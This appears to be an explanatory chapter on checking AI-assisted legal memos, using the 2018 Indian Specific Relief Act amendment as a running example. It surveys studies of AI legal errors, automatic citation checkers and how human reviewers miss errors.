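The Telangana High Court held in 2021 that the amendment applies even to pending cases. As Chatterjee explains, the judges' first main reason was that Parliament had replaced section 10 completely, which showed an intention to abolish the old rule. The second was that specific performance is a matter of procedure, and no litigant has a right to keep the old procedure. The Supreme Court took the opposite view in 2022, holding that section 10 affects the parties' substantive rights and so the amendment can't apply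 to earlier transactions.

When the Supreme Court recalled its 2022 judgment in 2024, it restored the High Court's decision but did not say which decision was right about the amendment. The lawyer Saha (2024) argues in *Rights, Remedies and Retrospectivity* that the 2022 finding is still good law because the 2024 judgment did not deal with it, although he finds the 2022 reasoning unconvincing. Another lawyer, Chatterjee, argues that the recall left no part of the 2022 judgment in force, and that the question is open until a court answers it.

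Saha and Chatterjee disagree reasonably, since both describe the 2024 judgment accurately and differ over the legal effect of a recall. Bar and Bench's report that the Court *held* the amendments retrospective is an error, because anyone who reads the judgment can see that the judges did not decide the point. A reviewer checking a memo can likewise treat a wrong statement as an error if reading the source would settle the matter, and a point as disputed if two lawyers could read all the same sources and still argue opposite sides in court.

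A later decision can narrow a dispute. LiveLaw's *2018 Amendment To Specific Relief Act Is Not Retrospective, Clarifies Supreme Court* (2025) reports that in October 2025 two judges, both from the 2024 bench, said the amendment does not apply to suits or transactions from before 1 October 2018. They said this in *Annamalai Versus Vasanthi and Others* (2025), the case about the 2010 agreement, in which the buyer had also sued before the amendment. A buyer who signed a contract in June 2018 and sued in 2019 could still argue that the statement about transactions went further than the case required. This argument is respectable but weak, because a lower court is unlikely to disregard a recent and direct statement by the Supreme Court.

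A reviewer should record a disputed point in enough detail for a colleague to reconsider it later. For the June 2018 contract, the entry might be:

| | |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the 2018 amendment govern a contract of June 2018 if the buyer sued in 2019? |
| Authority for "no" | *Annamalai* (Supreme Court, 2025) |
| Authority for "yes" | Telangana High Court, 2021, restored in 2024 without a ruling on this point |
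| Reviewer's view | Probably not |
| Effect on the conclusion | The court keeps its discretion, and hardship counts again |
| Last checked | October 2026 |

The date matters because an entry made in March 2025, when Chatterjee wrote, would have listed no Supreme Court authority in force on either side. The client can see from the effect on the conclusion whether the dispute matters. If the buyer would win under either rule, the memo needs only a sentence about the dispute.

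A memo can take either side of a disputed point and pass the check, even if the reviewer prefers the other, as long as it mentions both. If it presents its side as settled, it fails even if a court later agrees with it, because the client can't see the risk. Calling settled law disputed is also an error. For example, it would have been wrong to tell the buyer in 2021 that it was uncertain whether the amendment applied to his contract, because the disagreement is only about earlier contracts and suits.

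### How confident AI systems are about the amendment

A study from August 2026 tested AI systems on this area of law. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, wrote 60 scenarios on Indian contract law, based on decided cases but without names or dates that would identify them. Ten were about specific relief and the 2018 amendment. In early 2026 the researchers put all 60 to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI through the interfaces that ordinary users see. They told each system to answer as a senior jurist, with a definitive verdict, the statutory authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. (They also surveyed law students about how they check AI answers.)

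The main measure is the high-confidence error rate, the share of all questions that a system got wrong while giving a confidence of 9 or 10.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity (Sonar) | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 60 questions | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Correct, 10 on specific relief | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

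The 31.7% figure covers the whole test, so it does not show how often Meta AI was wrong about the amendment. Meta AI got five of the ten questions on specific relief wrong, all with high confidence. The other 14 of its 19 confident errors were on different topics.

The three systems gave 40 wrong answers in total, and 32 of those had a confidence score of 9 or 10. A lawyer who checked only the answers with lower scores would have missed four-fifths of the errors. John and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to give a definitive verdict may have pushed the scores up.

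John and colleagues suggest that the many judgments from before 2018 may outweigh the newer statute in a model's output, which they call "precedent overfitting". This would explain the Indian memo well, but the study has little evidence for it. Accuracy was already falling from one topic to the next, and each system got only one more question wrong on specific relief than on the topic before. At least one of the ten questions was a control that did not involve the amendment. The researchers also say they could not see inside the systems to find the cause.

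The question of whether the amendment applies to earlier contracts shows how hard it is to mark answers on unsettled law. Meta AI treated the point as settled, failed to mention that the Supreme Court had recalled its 2022 judgment, and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. Under the marking scheme, an answer had to recognise that the law was uncertain, although the prompt required a definitive verdict. The scheme may also have been out of date, because the paper never mentions *Annamalai*, which the Supreme Court had decided months before the test.

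Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, invented a "7-day cure period", an error that had nothing to do with old precedents. Under the new section 20, a buyer must give the seller at least 30 days' written notice before paying someone else to perform the contract and claiming the cost. Reading the section would have exposed the error straight away.

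## What automatic checkers can and cannot catch

Software can do part of the correctness check. An automatic checker flags the parts of a finished text that may be wrong. Its recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Judging a checker requires both figures, because one that flagged every citation would have perfect recall for citation errors but save no time.

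### How a checker works

A typical checker splits the text into claims, retrieves a source for each one, compares the two, and flags or passes the claim. Suppose it receives the Indian memo's statement that hardship to the seller is a ground for refusal, with a citation to paragraph 22 of a real judgment. The checker fetches the judgment and asks a language model whether paragraph 22 supports the claim. It does, so the claim passes. But Parliament removed that ground in 2018, and the checker misses the change because it looks only at the source the memo cited.

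Checkers differ mainly in what they compare. A database lookup compares a citation's details with a stored record. A claim-by-claim checker compares each statement with a passage of text. A model used as a grader reads and scores the whole answer.

*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) describes a lookup system for Indian law. The system stores judgments and statutes as a network whose links record which cases cite or overrule others. When a model writes an answer, the system checks whether each cited case is in the network, whether a later case overruled it, and whether the cited cases conflict. It also checks whether each cited statute is still in force. In a small test on 51 Supreme Court judgments, the system accepted all eight real case names and rejected both invented ones.

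An answer that passes is labelled "VALID", which Bose defines to mean only that the collection contains the cited cases and has no record of an overruling or a conflict. The label also depends on how current the records are. In his worked example, a person refused bail asks whether they can apply again, and the program reports that section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973 has not been repealed. But India replaced that Code on 1 July 2024, although it can still govern older cases.

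Such a lookup, like a citator, could pass the Indian memo even if its records were perfect, because Parliament amended the Specific Relief Act but did not repeal it.

### The Princeton test

Liu and colleagues measured how well AI agents find the five types of citation error that the researchers had seen in court filings. They took 1,000 short excerpts from real appellate briefs and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by older language models about what a case had held, of which only 42 were right. They kept 390 of these 1,300 excerpts for the test. Most of the agents could search CourtListener and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt, and all had to return any faulty text.

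| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Claude Code, an agent program from Anthropic, had similar access to CourtListener and the web. Based on the figures, GPT-5 with search gave about one false warning per excerpt, while Claude Code gave about one for every six excerpts. Half of the excerpts had at most two citations, so a lawyer using GPT-5 would spend a lot of time checking sound ones. Claude Code would waste less of the lawyer's time but miss more than a third of the errors.

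Recall also depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Citation does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name does not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |

(The paper gives a margin of error of 14 points for Claude Code's pincite figure, which doesn't fit a number so close to zero, so the exact value is doubtful.)

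Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest type of error to detect, although pincite errors had the lowest recall for five of the six systems they tested with search. Reasoning can't confirm a page number that is missing from CourtListener's copy of an opinion, but checking a pincite would be fairly mechanical with page-numbered text. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes judgement even when the whole opinion is available.

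The perfect scores at the top of the table come from an easy test. The researchers made fake citations by using series of law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Chatbots usually invent more realistic citations. The researchers also made no changes to citations missing from CourtListener, so the test doesn't measure how well a checker would spot an invented case with a Westlaw number.

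Those unchanged citations did show how checkers treat a failed lookup. All 132 were real, so every warning about them was a false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often found the case by searching for its content, which confirmed that the case existed but didn't check the Westlaw number. A lawyer therefore needs to know whether "verified" means that the checker confirmed the full citation or only that the case exists.

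Most of GPT-5's misses came from unfinished work. In 36.7% of them, it reached the 30-step limit before verifying the citation. Another 30.6% were reliability failures, such as stopping early, overlooking part of the excerpt or returning results in the wrong format. These problems are likely to be worse in a full brief, since the longest one the researchers collected had 193 pages and over 1,000 citations. A useful report therefore lists every citation the checker examined, because the checker may never have reached a citation that has no warning.

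A few apparent false alarms were real errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs. After GPT-5 flagged them, the researchers corrected their answer key.

### How often a warning is right

A checker's precision depends on how common errors are. In the benchmark, about a quarter of the citations were wrong (1,107 of 4,499). Most documents a lawyer checks should have a far lower error rate. GPT-5.1's rate of invented and mismatched citations, for instance, was 6.57%.

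Let *p* be the share of citations that are wrong, *r* the checker's recall, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of sound citations that it flags. Then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Putting Claude Code's recall and precision into this formula, with *p* at 24.6%, gives a false-alarm rate of about 6.4%. For GPT-5 with search it is about 40%. If both rates stay the same when only 5% of citations are wrong, 1,000 citations would produce these results:

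| | Wrong citations flagged | Sound citations flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 246 wrong (as in the benchmark) | 155 | 49 | 76% |
| Claude Code, 50 wrong | 31 | 61 | 34% |
| GPT-5, 246 wrong | 208 | 301 | 41% |
| GPT-5, 50 wrong | 42 | 380 | 10% |

Claude Code is the same checker in both cases, but its precision falls from 76% to roughly 34% because there are fewer wrong citations to find and more correct ones to flag by mistake.

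These numbers are approximate because the benchmark scores pieces of text, and one citation can contain several. A real document would also have a different mix of errors from the benchmark, which has about as many wrong pincites as invented cases. But neither detail affects the direction of the change, so a vendor's precision figure means little without the error rate in the vendor's test.

A warning that is right 34% of the time is still useful, because a flagged citation would be about seven times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. The absence of a warning also helps, though less than a lawyer might hope. Claude Code would pass about 908 of the 1,000 citations, and 19 of those (2%) would be wrong. If a brief had ten citations and errors were independent, the chance of at least one bad citation would be about 40% before the check and 19% if the checker flagged none of them.

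### Comparing each claim with its source

Claim-by-claim checking depends first on splitting the text into claims properly. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested RefChecker, a program that splits an answer into claims and labels each one by whether the source supports it, contradicts it or does neither. They ran it on 152 AI-written answers about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code, and a legal expert reviewed the 968 claims it produced.

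The splitting seems to have worked well. Das and colleagues report that about 98% of the extracted claims were valid, but this figure covers only 851 of them. Elsewhere they report that the expert accepted 838 of the 968, or 87%. Neither figure includes claims the program failed to extract.

The comparison was weaker. When RefChecker labelled a claim as supported, it was right 85% of the time for data protection and 89% for the civil code. It was very poor at finding contradictions, with an F1 score of 4.4% for data protection and 28.1% for the civil code. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The underlying figures imply that it found 9 of the 31 real contradictions and gave about 60 false warnings.

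Thirty-one is a small number, and RefChecker ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Some of the contradictions it missed may have received the "neither" label, which would still send a reviewer to the source. Even so, missing a contradiction is serious, because a claim that reverses a court's holding uses much the same words as an accurate one. Westlaw's answer about *Robers*, for example, attributed to the Supreme Court the opposite of what it held.

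A newer design separates the checker from the writer. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent, the Drafter, writes an answer from retrieved passages. A second agent, the Critic, receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the draft into claims and labels each as supported, partly supported, unsupported or cited to the wrong source. This avoids part of the problem with asking a chatbot about its own answer, where the earlier reasoning is still in the conversation. But both agents run on the same model, so they may make the same mistakes about the law.

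Two people with legal training labelled 148 of these claims without knowing the Critic's labels, and agreed with each other on 131. Measured against their labels for those 131, the Critic's warnings had 80% precision and 88% recall.

The recall figure probably overstates the Critic's recall in ordinary use. Qian and colleagues chose equal numbers of claims from each of the Critic's four labels, so it had flagged about three-quarters of the sample. The published percentages fit only one set of counts, in which the Critic passed 35 of the 131 claims and the annotators judged 11 of those 35, nearly a third, under-supported. With so few claims, the true share could be anywhere from under 20% to nearly 50%.

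Suppose the Critic passed 800 of every 1,000 claims and flagged 200, with the same error rates. It would catch about 160 under-supported claims and miss about 250, for a recall of about 39%. The Critic's labels exactly matched the annotators' only 45.8% of the time, so a warning is a reason to open the source, but it doesn't reliably identify what is wrong.

The full system answered 70.8% of 185 legal questions with the right conclusion and every citation leading to a retrieved passage, against 59.5% for the best alternative. Qian and colleagues do not credit the Critic with this gain. The system released any answer in the correct format, whatever the Critic's verdict, and 98.6% of runs ended with the first draft.

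In another version, the system released a draft only if the Critic's tool had verified at least 95% of its claims. Most answers then went through several rewrites, and accuracy fell to 48.1%. A lawyer who tells a model to keep rewriting a memo until a checker finds no faults may therefore get a worse memo. Correcting the flagged sentences individually is safer.

The Critic also has trouble with claims that something is absent. In one example, the draft stated that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The Critic marked the claim as unsupported because the clause was about something else. But no single clause could have supported the claim, and confirming it requires reading the whole contract. Similarly, no single citation can support a memo's statement that no later decision has questioned a rule, and confirming it requires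 a larger search, through all the later decisions.

### Models that grade a whole answer

A single mark for a whole answer can hide serious errors in parts of it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on an assigned case, and the official examiners marked it out of 100. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

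| Judgment written by | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three judgments that the examiners failed. It also gave them similar marks, with a range of 5 compared with the examiners' 29.

GPT-4o's marks were closest to the examiners' on style and language, where it gave each judgment 8 out of 10 and they gave 7, 7 and 3. The marks were furthest apart on the use of legal provisions. GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 out of 30, while the examiners gave all three 0 because the models had cited articles that were irrelevant, misapplied or nonexistent. The workflow Karp and colleagues describe included no step for looking up the cited articles, and the examiners themselves found the judgments convincing at first glance.

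Three judgments on one case are a very small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. In the GANDR study, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did much better on a narrower task. It rated whether each answer reached the right conclusion, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with those of two annotators. The annotators were collaborators on the project, so independent markers might agree with the model less. A firm that wants a model to grade its memos should give it one specific question at a time and compare a sample of its marks with a lawyer's.

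### Dividing the work

A checker can look up case names, courts, dates and references, provided its database contains the case. It can also compare quotations with the original, using an ordinary text search once the right judgment is open. For these checks, a person only has to deal with the failures, such as a case missing from the database or a quotation that doesn't match.

A checker can only suggest what to read first when a reviewer is deciding whether a source supports a claim. The reviewer can start with the flagged claims, but should also read the source for every claim the conclusion depends on, flagged or not. In the Indian memo, those claims are the rules on discretion and hardship. The reviewer should also check pincites against the source, unless the checker has page-numbered text. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who relied on an AI tool's review.

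The checkers described here examine only what is in the text, so a clean report is weak evidence that nothing is missing. They would produce the same report on the Indian memo whether or not Parliament had passed the 2018 amendment, so the report is no evidence about whether the memo missed a change in the law. Running a second checker that works the same way doesn't help.

Software can help find law that a memo omits if it researches the legal question without seeing the memo. The reviewer can ask a different research tool which statutes and judgments govern the dispute, then compare its list with the memo's authorities. Any source that appears only on the new list is worth reading. Even if the lists match, both tools may have missed the same law.

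## Which errors survive human review

A person has to judge whatever an automatic checker can't, and people miss errors too. The errors most likely to remain in the memo after every check are real cases that it misdescribes and law that it leaves out, because neither looks wrong on the page. An invented case should rarely remain, since anyone who looks it up will fail to find it.

It is unknown how often lawyers miss each type of error, because no published experiment appears to have planted errors in legal work and counted how many practising lawyers found. The studies in Williams's July 2026 review of the evidence on legal AI covered hallucinations in general chatbots, errors in commercial research tools, law professors' preferences between AI and human answers, and citation checking. The citation study by Liu and colleagues did plant errors, but it used programs rather than lawyers to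 check for them.

Cost is one reason for the lack of trials with experienced lawyers. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has run several trials on students. He says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he would love to repeat them with experienced lawyers, but he would need roughly 100 of them for three hours each and has not found the money.

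Court filings show some of the errors that survive review. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, observed that these errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. But the known errors in filings are only those that review missed and a judge or opponent then noticed, so they don't show how many errors lawyers caught before filing or how many nobody has noticed. The closest evidence on how often errors survive review comes from law students, paid online workers and doctors.

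### Trials with law students

Schwarcz and three colleagues ran the most relevant trial in autumn 2025, with about 100 second- and third-year law students. The subject, chosen to be unfamiliar, was servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions on goods that bind later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, sets out the four tasks:

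| Task | Time limit | Who used AI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo combining five sources into one rule | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise that second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

The revision task most closely resembles reviewing AI output, because the students had to decide which of the model's changes to keep. Students with weak memos tended to improve them, while those with strong memos often made them slightly worse.

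Schwarcz's explanation, which he calls speculation, is that the students were tired after nearly three hours, had little time, and deferred too much to the model. He says a model can make a writer's wording less precise, and that people easily overlook ambiguity in their own writing because they already know what they meant.

Chance could explain part of the result. A memo that scored well partly through luck tends to score lower the next time, however its author revises it, and a weak memo tends to score higher. A comparison group that revised without AI would have separated this effect from the model's, but every student used AI to revise. The trial also doesn't show how many of the model's errors the students missed, because the graders scored the quality of the memos.

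Earlier trials don't settle whether strong writers are generally at risk. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that GPT-4 improved the quality of students' legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently, and helped the least skilled students most. Schwarcz says a later trial with newer tools helped strong students too. He therefore suspects that the harm comes from revising finished work in a hurry, not from AI assistance itself.

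In the first task, students who used AI were told to check its output against the five sources and ask follow-up questions. Their memos were 50% to 70% better than those of students without AI, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. They also wrote better memos in the third task, when nobody had AI, although the professors had expected students who relied on AI to understand the rule less well. The advantage in the third task disappeared once the professors accounted for the quality of each student's first memo, which suggests that the AI users had understood the law better.

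The other large trial of law students could not have measured missed errors. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper published by Harvard Law School, reports that 206 students read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. Each student saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of important words, both, or neither. Highlighting cut the time by about 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while the summary alone changed nothing.

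The researchers chose the three complaints from a set of 100, using only the 58 whose AI summaries two attorneys had both rated as ready to publish. The trial therefore shows that students can work faster with good AI output, but not what they would have done with the other 42 summaries. Nielsen and colleagues name the effect of AI mistakes on users as a key subject for future research.

### Checking an AI's figures against a table

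The best data on which errors people catch come from outside law. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 people in the US to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time. Above each table was a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. (Scopes are categories of emissions. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, for example.)

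The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, so they could control which ones were wrong and imitate mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. They counted only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A miscopied number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
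| A real number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A real number that did not meet the task's definition of emissions | 31% |

Although the definition was at the bottom of every screen, participants caught fewer than half of the errors of the last type, which is worse than chance.

Lawyers reviewing a memo face similar errors. An invented citation is like a miscopied number, because comparing the text with its source exposes it. A real case that does not support the memo's claim is like a number that breaks the definition. The case is in the database and the number is in the table, so only someone who applies the rule will see the problem. The percentages won't apply to lawyers, since the participants were online workers paid about £2 for the task, without a lawyer's professional duty to check.

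The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this trial as evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It notes that people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

Both findings are in the trial, but the effect of effort was mixed. Half of the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other half, at 68% against 66%. The finding about attitudes rests on the minority of participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Among them, those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate.

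Participants probably did not understand the rules well enough to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, which is a likelier explanation for the 31% than trust in AI. On one table the suggestion was correct, but seeing why required knowledge of two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions, and only 21% of participants accepted it. If participants had trusted the AI too much, more of them would have accepted that suggestion.

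Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on both the tables they judged correctly and those they got wrong, so a supervisor could not have identified the careful reviewers by timing them. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, although the bonus was small (£0.75).

### What people say about their own checking

Trials show what people miss when they check AI output, but many people check only some of the time. John and colleagues, who tested AI systems on Indian contract law (discussed above), also surveyed 380 Indian law students, 52.6% of whom said they verified AI output only "sometimes". While 81.6% knew that submitting an invented case could lead to proceedings for contempt of court, 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

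Students who had repeatedly come across fake citations rated their manual checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that a bad experience may teach students to check. It could also work the other way, because a student who rarely looks up citations will rarely discover a fake. The survey used a convenience sample and self-reported habits, so it can't separate the two explanations.

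People without a lawyer seem to check less, or at least to mention it less. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. About 17% reported verifying the advice independently, and in 30 threads (19.6%) the poster asked for the community's opinion while it could still affect what they did.

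Because people who didn't mention checking may still have done so, Owens and colleagues treat the share who did not verify as an upper limit. But their study counted asking a second chatbot as "independent verification." Fifteen posts described comparing several models, and models can give the same wrong answer.

### Why subtle errors pass

Fluent writing persuades experts as well as beginners. In the study by Karp and colleagues, the examiners failed three AI-written judgments that they had at first thought legally sound. Best Law Firms' *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* quotes Michael Wilner, a federal judge in California, as writing that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued) by the authorities" cited in a brief that contained AI-generated citations. His wish to read them was the only reason he discovered that some did not exist.

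His search would not have revealed whether the brief misdescribed a real case. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* likewise said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations are harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

A draft also influences how a reader thinks about the question, an effect called anchoring. Someone who reads a memo about hardship will start asking whether the hardship is serious enough, and may never ask whether hardship still matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and its suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions.

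Fatigue and time pressure probably make this worse, though the evidence is thin. Schwarcz only suspects they explain the revision results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts with advice from an AI estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, but when they did abandon one, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

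The reader's expertise matters most when the AI misdescribes the law. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that experienced lawyers and judges will notice more hallucinations than law students, and that people with no legal training will accept any plausible statement in good legal prose. It does not test this experimentally, but medical research offers some support. *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarises one study in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong AI recommendations, and another suggesting that wrong advice also affects medically trained people who understand AI.

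Expertise helps less with omissions, because nothing on the page prompts the reader to use it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems, which together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers might do better, but they would also have to notice something that is not there.

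### How many errors two checks leave

Suppose a memo contains two invented citations, four misdescribed cases and two omissions. A reviewer reads it for reasonableness, then checks it for correctness. The percentages in this example are assumptions because nobody has measured the real ones.

The reasonableness check catches 10% of the invented citations, 20% of the misdescribed cases and 30% of the omissions. It does best on omissions because writing out the opposing argument may lead the reviewer to a missing exception. Of the errors that remain, the correctness check catches 99% of the invented citations, 80% of the misdescribed cases and 40% of the omissions.

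An error survives if both checks miss it. A misdescribed case has a 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, chance of surviving, so if there are four, an average of 0.64 will survive.

| Error | In the draft | Missed by reasonableness check | Missed by correctness check | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 2 | 90% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Misdescribed case | 4 | 80% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Omission | 2 | 70% | 60% | 0.84 |
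| Total | 8 | | | 1.50 |

The two checks remove more than 80% of the errors, yet an average of 1.5 remain. The memo is clean only if the reviewer catches all eight. If each catch is independent of the others, the chance of that is:

0.991² × 0.84⁴ × 0.58² ≈ 0.16

About one memo in six would therefore have no errors. But the catches probably aren't independent, because a tired reviewer may miss several errors in the same memo. The average would still be 1.5 missed errors per memo, but they would be concentrated in fewer memos, so more than 16% of memos would have no errors.

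Invented citations and omissions each account for a quarter of the errors in the draft, but omissions make up 56% of the errors that remain after review and invented citations about 1%. If a reviewer already catches 99% of invented citations, catching the rest would remove only 0.02 errors per memo. Raising the catch rate for omissions in the correctness check from 40% to 80% would remove 0.56.

By the same arithmetic, a reviewer's record can look better than it is. A supervisor who sees no fake cases in a year of filings may conclude that review is working, even when most memos contain a misdescribed case or an omission that nobody has noticed.

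### Whether the first check creates false confidence

The main objection to checking reasonableness first is that a reviewer who has just judged a memo well reasoned may read its sources less critically. If the reviewer in the example catches 60% of the remaining misdescribed cases instead of 80%, the expected number that survive review doubles from 0.64 to 1.28. The expected total for all errors rises to 2.14, and the chance that the memo has no errors left falls to 7%.

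At that point the reviewer would do better to skip the reasonableness check. Going straight to the correctness check, with the original 80% catch rate, would leave 0.8 misdescribed cases and 2.02 errors in total. The reasonableness check catches a fifth of misdescribed cases, so it helps with them only if the reviewer then catches more than 75% of the rest. A fairly small loss of attention, from 80% to 75%, cancels the benefit, because missing a quarter of the remaining four fifths leaves the same 20% that the correctness check would miss by itself.

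It is unclear whether reviewers lose attention in this way. Beck and colleagues tested a related idea by making the AI's first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. They expected this early impression to affect how participants judged the remaining seven, but it made no meaningful difference. However, they also cite earlier research in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Three correct numbers may also give reviewers less reason to trust an AI than a whole argument they have tested and approved.

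The objection is therefore plausible but unproven, and a firm can guard against it with little effort. The reviewer can record the result of the first check as "reasoning holds, nothing verified" and begin the second with every row of the proposition table marked unchecked. The firm can also give the correctness check to a colleague who receives the propositions without the argument connecting them. That colleague won't be swayed by a well-built argument, but will also be less able to notice missing law.

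### Forming a view before reading the draft

A reviewer can reduce anchoring by writing down the governing rule and a likely answer before opening the memo. The reviewer then has an independent answer to compare with the memo's.

In two experiments, people gave their own answers before seeing the AI's advice, and wrong advice still changed some of their minds. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* first gave their own estimates, then moved them across a clinically important threshold to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments.

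*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with people at West Point, the US military academy, on an identification task. Participants gave an answer and then saw AI advice that sometimes contradicted it. They switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than this.

These figures show that forming a view before seeing the advice does not fully protect people from its errors. To measure how much it helps, researchers would need to compare these people with others who saw the advice first. The West Point result also suggests that a lawyer who has written down a wrong answer may stick to it. A reviewer who disagrees with the memo should therefore check the sources before deciding which answer is right.

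Agreement between the reviewer and the AI can also be misleading. *What's the Difference?* describes research in which AI advice reinforced pathologists' mistaken estimates when it matched them, an effect the researchers call false confirmation. A lawyer who studied Indian contract law before 2018 could easily write down the outdated rule that specific performance is discretionary, find the same rule in the memo, and feel surer of it.

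In the Minnesota trial, students who worked through the sources with AI understood the rule better than those who worked alone. This is a reason not to insist that reviewers who know little about an area form a first view without help. They may do better to read a current treatise or statute before forming one.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the first review

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, provided they don't both miss the same ones. Suppose a colleague repeats the correctness check in the worked example with the same catch rates, and the two reviewers' misses are independent. The expected number of surviving errors then falls from 1.5 to 0.63, and the chance of an error-free memo rises from 16% to 49%.

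If the colleague uses the same database and search terms, they may find none of the omissions that the first reviewer missed. In that case, an average of 0.97 errors survive review, and the chance that none survive is 30%. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the systems together found 93 because they missed different ones.

Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the same AI suggestions influenced all of them. Two lawyers who read the same draft may both approve it because it misled them both. The second reviewer should therefore receive the question and the facts first, list the law that seems to govern, and then read the draft. They should not see the first reviewer's notes until they have finished their own review.

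Keeping the reviews separate also lets a firm estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds five errors and the second finds four, including two of the first reviewer's five, or 40%. If the second reviewer also catches about 40% of all errors, the four they found imply a total of about ten. Together the reviewers found seven, so about three remain.

The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find. But both reviewers tend to catch the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. An omission that neither could have noticed doesn't affect the calculation.

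A second reviewer does not help if each reviewer assumes the other has checked. More than one firm worked on the brief that misled Judge Wilner. He sanctioned K&L Gates for failing to check citations in AI-generated material its co-counsel had prepared, even after he had pointed out errors in the text.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

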